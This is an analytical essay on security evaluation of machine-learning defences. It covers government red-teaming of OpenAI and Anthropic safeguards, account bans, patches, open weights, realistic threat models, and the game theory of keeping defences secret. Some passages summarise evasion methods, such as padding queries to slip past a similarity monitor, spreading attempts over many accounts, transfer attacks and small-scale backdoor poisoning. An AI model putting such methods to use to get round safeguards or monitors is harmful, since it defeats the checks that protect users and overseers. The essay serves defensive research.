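Developers let some outside testers see far more than customers can. In 2025, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST (2025) announced that the work had led both companies to improve their security.

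OpenAI reported that AISI began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The company gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't made public
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger.

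It also switched off some safeguards for them. With one layer off, testers can examine the next without having to get past both.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic's account from the same period, describes giving government testers direct access to scores from its classifiers, which look for harmful content. It reports that sharing details of the safeguards let testers focus on the most promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". The AI Security Institute agreed that non-public tools and safeguard details had helped its evaluations.

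These testers come close to the fully informed attacker, and they found serious problems. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, they discovered a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biological safeguards. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time.

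Both companies therefore accept in practice that a safeguard should be tested against people who know how it works. They do not share that knowledge with the public, because information that helps a government tester refine an attack, such as classifier scores, would also help a criminal. Without it, however, other researchers can't check how well the safeguards work, and customers have to rely on accounts from the companies and the institutes.

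The documents that developers publish with their models can be weaker evidence. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse a fixed set of known attacks. They urge companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system, although participants in their own contest weren't told this. They ask academic designers to release their code and make their defences easy for others to test with attacks.

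### Monitoring, bans and patches

Providers of language models can reasonably object that they can respond during an attack, unlike someone who has published an image classifier. They can watch the traffic, ban an account and change the system overnight, so an attack that needs 250 attempts may be stopped before it succeeds.

The contest results allow a rough estimate of how much a ban would help. In one of the GPT-5 Mini challenges with Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2% of submissions succeeded. If the provider banned each account after ten failures, and every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed with about 2% of accounts and would need 35 accounts for an even chance of at least one success. In the same challenge with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12% of submissions succeeded, so the attacker would succeed with 72% of accounts before the ban. Bans therefore help most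 when the model is already hard to attack. A skilled attacker would do better than the average contestant.

Monitoring can also give the defender a secret that changes with use. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) assumes that attackers have a defence's source code and thresholds, but not the history that each installation keeps of its own traffic. One part of his system uses that history to become stricter towards a source that keeps sending suspicious messages. In one test, after ten messages just below the threshold, it blocked a later message that scored even lower. Against a detector in the same paper that used no such history, an attacker who knew how it scored text reduced the number of attacks it caught from 19 out of 20 to none. Munirathinam ran these small tests on his own software, and none included an attacker who switched between sources to avoid being tracked.

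Account bans can miss attackers who use prompt injection, because the attacker plants text on a web page or in an email and a model running under the victim's account reads it. The attacker may need an account to practise on the target, but can practise on another system instead. The transfer attacker in the web-agent study never queried the target, so the target's provider would have had no failed attempts to notice.

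Providers can patch flaws quickly once they know about them. CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a criminal would keep a working attack secret, and the provider couldn't fix it until someone noticed the damage or found the same flaw independently.

A patch may also stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained models on known attacks, and new attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Training a detector to be stricter can also cause more false alarms. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the WARD detector on their attack pages, the success rate of the fixed pop-ups fell from around 90% to zero, but the share of harmless pop-ups that set off an alarm rose from 1% to 39% for the computer-use agent and to 77% for the browser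 agent. Few users would put up with that many false alarms. The researchers also didn't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

Monitoring and patching are real defences, and a threat model can include them by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets or how long an attack stays useful. A provider who relies on them should test them as part of the system, against attackers who know about the limits and try to get round them. Studies of fixed defences don't include such tests, and may overstate the danger to a well-monitored service. They also give no grounds for assuming that monitoring makes up for a weak filter.

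### When the weights are public

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer can't see failed attacks on those copies or ban the people running them. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make people who have the old one switch. An attacker has white-box access and can make as many attempts as their computers allow.

For jailbreaks, the change is greater still, because the attacker also controls the model. They can leave out the system prompt and any filter that runs as a separate program. They can also train the model further to weaken its refusals, a threat that *AlcaTRAz* excludes because a defence that works on prompts can't address it. OpenAI lent its helpful-only models to a government institute for testing, but someone with open weights can try to make a similar version themselves.

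Prompt injection is different because the victim runs the system. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a published model. Someone who sends the assistant a malicious email can study the weights in advance, as Zhan and colleagues' attacker did, but can't change the company's copy or turn off its filters. The company can keep the filters private, watch for repeated attempts and limit what the assistant may do without approval.

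Having the weights also doesn't help with every attack. Nasr and colleagues ran a search attack that used only the models' responses. Against models with no added defence, it needed a median of 14 queries for Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are secret.

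## Is the fully informed attacker realistic, and can secrecy help?

The attackers in the last two sections usually knew how the defence worked, and many had the model's weights. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have argued that such attackers hardly exist outside research papers, or that the benefits of protecting against them don't justify the drawbacks. More recently, others have tried to measure how much secrecy helps the defender.

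### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on adversarial examples (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). The attacker receives a random picture, may change it by a small amount, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called these toy games with no link to any specific security problem. They looked for a real product that someone could attack only by making changes too small to see, and couldn't find one.

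Papers often gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever model the car uses. Similarly, a driver who wants to evade a traffic camera can buy a clear spray intended to make the number plate unreadable in photographs.

The rules also leave out attackers who submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this easier. Other attackers make large changes. Gilmer and colleagues tried such changes on the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they changed the background and left the digit readable, the defended model failed on every picture. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled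 the model, after a median of six queries and without any knowledge of how it worked.

In these examples, the usual rules make the attacker too weak because they allow only tiny changes. But Gilmer and colleagues also worried that the rules may assume the attacker knows too much. For example, a social network might ban a user the first time they upload a forbidden picture, so it may be unrealistic to assume that this user knows the filter's model and training set. Gilmer and colleagues quoted the warning from Huang and colleagues about excessive pessimism.

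The game with small changes is still useful for showing that a defence is weak. If tiny changes fool a classifier, an attacker who can also make large ones will fool it too. Passing the test means much less, as the digits show. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of it and said so in the paper. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether attackers can find its errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

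The paper ends by cautioning that designers had reported successful tests of at least 18 defences against informed attackers, and later researchers had shown that the defences didn't work. This supports worst-case testing, but Gilmer and colleagues concluded that worst-case robustness is too hard to measure reliably. They preferred to test models on kinds of change that the designers had kept out of training. Such a test shows how a model copes with unsophisticated attackers, but it would not have revealed that those 18 defences were vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

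### What phishers were doing in 2022

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do. They worked with a security company to examine a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for people to check. The researchers went through about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

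The phishers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Email spammers had used similar tricks for decades. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had used gradients, though they admitted that nobody can be sure of this from the page alone.

However, the sample came only from pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attack had worked perfectly, the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would have seen it. Searches of a public database of more than 1,600 AI failure reports found two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but the database has the same weakness because it can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

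Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook fights spam. One layer checks whether a script is acting instead of a person, another whether the account is fake or stolen, and another whether the account behaves like a normal user's. Only the last layer examines the content and uses the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer generally can't tell which layer caught him. By contrast, only 20% of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 included experiments on real systems.

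Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which can mislead because the count leaves out the attackers' time and skill. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages' code without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth team used 9,982, about thirty times as many. But the winners were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42, while the fourth team had apparently automated most of its work. The third team was one person, who used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

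Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want every threat model to include the working time and computing that the attacker and defender would each need. They consider it appropriate for researchers to assume a fully informed attacker, and reasonable for a company with a limited budget to deal with more common threats first.

Current attacks are an unreliable guide to future ones because attackers choose their methods in response to the defences. Phishers who can get through by blurring a logo have no reason to compute a gradient. If a better detector stops the blurring, some will try something else, as spammers did when filters began catching misspelled words. Expertise may also become easier to get. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language models can break published defences without human help. Although the phishing study is good evidence about one kind of crime in one month of 2022, it is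 weak evidence about what a new defence will face over its lifetime.

### What companies let outsiders do

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build machine-learning systems 43 questions. They compared the answers with what researchers assume in six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, and two attacks on the privacy of training data.

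All six attacks were possible against some of the systems that people described. But the research often overestimated what attackers could do. Studies of poisoning and backdoors assumed that attackers could alter a larger share of the training data than companies usually expose. Studies of model stealing and of evasion by querying assumed that attackers could make too many queries. Companies generally let outsiders both query the model and see its outputs, or allow neither.

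Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the training data, which is too little for most published attacks but not all. One per cent was enough to ruin the spam filter SpamBayes in 2008, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Grosse and colleagues accept that attacks needing so little data exist and that companies need protection from them.

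The survey is a limited guide to real attackers. It asked what access companies give, not what someone might get through a leak or a break-in. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, personal contacts and online groups, so the participants may not be typical of the industry. The main findings concern access to data and queries. A designer can use them to set a realistic limit on how much data an attacker can poison, but they don't show that attackers won't learn how a defence works.

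### What a robust model costs

For Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, the question is whether protection is worth the money. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, making it robust lowers its accuracy by z, and a share p of its inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

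z = A × p.

If a normal model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at most 0.95 percentage points lower (z), or at least 94.05%, even before counting the cost of training it.

Robust image classifiers usually lose much more than that. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, report average accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 94.0% for 12 undefended models and 87.7% for 66 defended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. The two groups contain different kinds of network, so the defences may not explain the whole gap. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained the same network both ways on CIFAR-10:

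| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.6% | 51.6% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on ordinary pictures and raised it by 49.3 points on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when more than about 17.5% of the pictures are attacks, and few services face a share close to that.

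But mistakes rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a program that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may pay the money back, or a court can make them, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share for the network in the table falls from 17.5% to about 2%. If it costs a hundred times as much, the share is about 0.2%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much damage one attack can do, which varies far more between companies than their models' accuracy does.

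Goodfellow made a similar comparison in the 2018 paper and found that one defended model was worth using instead of an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure came from an attack with only ten steps, and a stronger attack would probably have made the defence look less worthwhile.

Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can also easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train. The search for adversarial examples explains only part of this increase. If the search takes ten steps before each update of the weights, each update needs about eleven times the work, so the rest would have to come from longer training or larger networks.

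Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures first. A company can require a credit card or an access key before anyone can query its model. It can digitally sign each training example and its label so that later tampering can be detected. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives an estimate of p. In one of their eight case studies, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and collected $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues think the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys, instead of looking for a face-recognition model that nobody could fool.

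Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also describe a case where little other than a robust model would have helped. Cylance sold an antivirus program to home users, so anyone could take it apart. Researchers found which pieces of text made the program treat a file as safe, and added them to malware. Raff and colleagues expect such cases to become more common, because once a company has closed the easier ways in, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

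Some of their other judgements look weaker now. They rated poisoning as unrealistic and saw little point in stealing a model that the thief could build instead. Since then, Souly and colleagues have published their backdoor results, and developers of language models have begun to treat unauthorised copying as a current threat.

Even where Raff and colleagues are right about cost, their argument is about which model to use and gives no reason to skip the test. Testing a model against an attacker who knows its full design takes time, but it doesn't make the model less accurate. A company that keeps its normal model and relies on access keys and audits would still want to know that an informed attacker can reduce the model's accuracy to 2%, because that shows how much depends on them.

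### Testing the system around the model

Eykholt and colleagues object to testing a model in isolation. They say reviewers expect a defence to survive every present and future attack, but let attack papers assume access that no outsider could get. As a result, designers build almost every defence into the model. All 31 defences against evasion in the IBM toolbox that Eykholt and colleagues used either filter the model's inputs or try to improve the model.

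One criticised example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's record without permission, then makes other record requests to hide this from a detector. The employee knows the detector's weights, which doctors and nurses would have no reason to see. The paper also tested an employee who knew only part of the week's access log. The covering requests then escaped detection 25% of the time, compared with 100% when the employee knew the whole log. But even the partial log contained about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

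Eykholt and colleagues tested a defence outside the model by adding a monitor to the adversarially trained network. Attackers usually send many slightly different versions of the same picture, so the monitor compared each new picture with the last 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. They ran each attack 100 times, and every attempt eventually succeeded when there was no monitor. With the monitor, a gradient-based attack succeeded before the alarm went off in 7 of the 100 attempts, and an attack that used only the model's outputs did so in 13.

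The gradient-based attacker then tried to avoid the alarm by sending 35 unrelated pictures between steps, and succeeded 25 times. Eykholt and colleagues report that attacks with more padding almost always worked. They point out that the extra queries take time and may cost money. An attacker who underestimates the monitor's memory will set off the alarm, while one who overestimates it will only send more queries than necessary. They also mention that opening many accounts and sending one picture from each is a cheaper way round the monitor.

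A monitor like this can't catch someone who develops an attack on a surrogate model. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who has already prepared an adversarial example.

Eykholt and colleagues' own examples also show how easily designs leak. The face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, where outside researchers found them. The email-security company Proofpoint put its spam model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned, and researchers used them to train a surrogate model. Eykholt and colleagues reasonably treat such leaks as ordinary security failures that companies should fix, but a designer can't assume that every company using a defence will have fixed them.

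### What it costs to reveal a choice

Suppose an email provider must choose between two equally good spam filters, A and B. A spammer can prepare a message using a copy of A or a copy of B. The message gets through 80% of the time if the copy matches the provider's filter and 40% of the time if it doesn't (both figures are invented).

If the provider announces that it uses A, the spammer practises on A and succeeds 80% of the time. If the provider tosses a coin and keeps the result secret, the spammer can only guess. Half the guesses match, so the success rate is

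0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

Secrecy saves the provider 20 percentage points. If an employee leaks the result, the spammer is back to 80% until the provider tosses again.

The spammer may not need a leak. Suppose he has two messages, needs only one to get through, and each succeeds or fails independently once the provider has chosen a filter. He prepares one message using his copy of each filter. Whichever filter the provider uses, the matching message fails with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, so both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and he succeeds 88% of the time. He would have succeeded 96% of the time if he had known the filter, so secrecy lowers his success rate by 8 percentage points. With three messages, it lowers the rate by about 4 points. After a few dozen test messages, he would also be fairly sure which filter he was facing.

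If the provider tosses the coin again for every message, the spammer can't use earlier results to predict the next toss, but each message prepared this way still has a 60% chance of getting through. He might do better by looking for a message that gets past both filters.

Fenaux and colleagues studied a real version of this choice. The defender uses either a defended image classifier or an undefended one, and the attacker prepares pictures on a surrogate of either kind. They ran nine attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The table gives the average share of pictures that the targets misclassified, using one mid-ranking defended surrogate for each set of pictures.

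| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6% | 77% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24% | 57% | 32% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28% | 30% | 33% |

On average, the attacker did better by matching the defender's choice. Two of the weaker attacks didn't always follow this pattern.

Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to calculate what the defender loses by disclosing the choice. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the error rates were:

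| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to disclose should use a defended model, and the attacker will match it and cause errors on 36.41% of pictures. A defender who can keep the choice secret does best by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then gets 36.07% with either surrogate:

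0.2153 × 58.16% + 0.7847 × 30.01% = 36.07%
0.2153 × 34.84% + 0.7847 × 36.41% = 36.07%.

Disclosure worsens the defender's result by 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each attack on each set of pictures. Disclosure did no harm in 7 of the 18 cases and worsened the result by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other 11. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did no harm on CIFAR-10 and worsened the result by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

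These losses are far smaller than the 20 points in the spam example because, of the two real options, the defended model is usually much safer. The defender therefore gains little by sometimes using the undefended one. A defender who followed the ImageNet strategy would run an undefended model about a fifth of the time, which would be a serious risk if anyone obtained the weights.

The calculation also assumes that a defender who discloses must commit to one kind of model and name it. If the defender instead published the odds, 21.53% undefended and 78.47% defended, and hid only which model was in use, the attacker would still get 36.07%, because the sums above already assume that the attacker knows the odds. All the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the result of a random choice, which is the same kind of secret that Shannon's ciphers rely on.

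Secrecy can help more against attackers who guess badly. On CIFAR-10, the same attack caused errors on 29.47% of pictures when the attacker correctly prepared for a defended model, and on 15.68% when the attacker prepared for an undefended one. Game-theoretic analysis doesn't count this benefit because it assumes the attacker chooses a good strategy.

Researchers studying transfer had made that same bad guess for years, using only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2. The study that best supports keeping some details secret therefore also found that tests with a poorly informed attacker had understated the increase in error by a factor of almost four.

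### Three claims about secrecy

People who defend secrecy may be claiming that it makes attacks harder, that it is enough protection by itself, or that testers should rate a defence more highly for it.

Few people dispute that secrecy can make attacks harder. Fenaux and colleagues measured a small effect, and tests of the language-model defence MELON showed a larger one. These findings are compatible with the rule proposed by Carlini and colleagues, which concerns what a designer may assume. A company can follow that rule and still keep its design private. The benefit of secrecy has to be measured for each system, and secrecy also makes independent checks harder.

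None of the critics says that secrecy is enough. Fenaux and colleagues note that security shouldn't rest on obscurity alone, and Eykholt and colleagues want several layers of defence. But Fenaux and colleagues come close to relying on secrecy when they choose which attacks to study. They exclude attacks that need the model's weights or many queries, because companies guard the weights and can limit queries. Defenders of worst-case testing would object to both exclusions, since weights sometimes leak and attackers can spread their queries over many accounts.

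Researchers disagree mainly about whether secrecy should count in an evaluation. Carlini and colleagues would count a secret that meets their conditions, such as a cipher key, but not the design of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues think defences against attackers with limited knowledge deserve study too, though they know some people think this violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Gilmer and colleagues want assumptions about the attacker's knowledge to be based on the particular system under threat. Eykholt and colleagues would make attackers find out for themselves how the system works, and would count the risk of being caught while doing so.

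Whether to assume a fully informed attacker depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. A researcher who publishes a defence tells every attacker how it works, so they can't count secrecy as part of its protection. A company estimating its likely losses for next year's budget can reasonably include the protection it gets from a secret that will probably last the year.

Suppose attacks on a company's filter succeed 10% of the time while the filter's design is secret and 90% of the time once attackers know it. If the company puts the chance that attackers already know the design at 20%, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 26%. The company should report all three numbers and not just the average, because testers can measure the two success rates but the 20% is a guess that depends on employees, server security and luck. It should also say how long it would take to replace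 the filter after a leak, since attacks would succeed 90% of the time until then.
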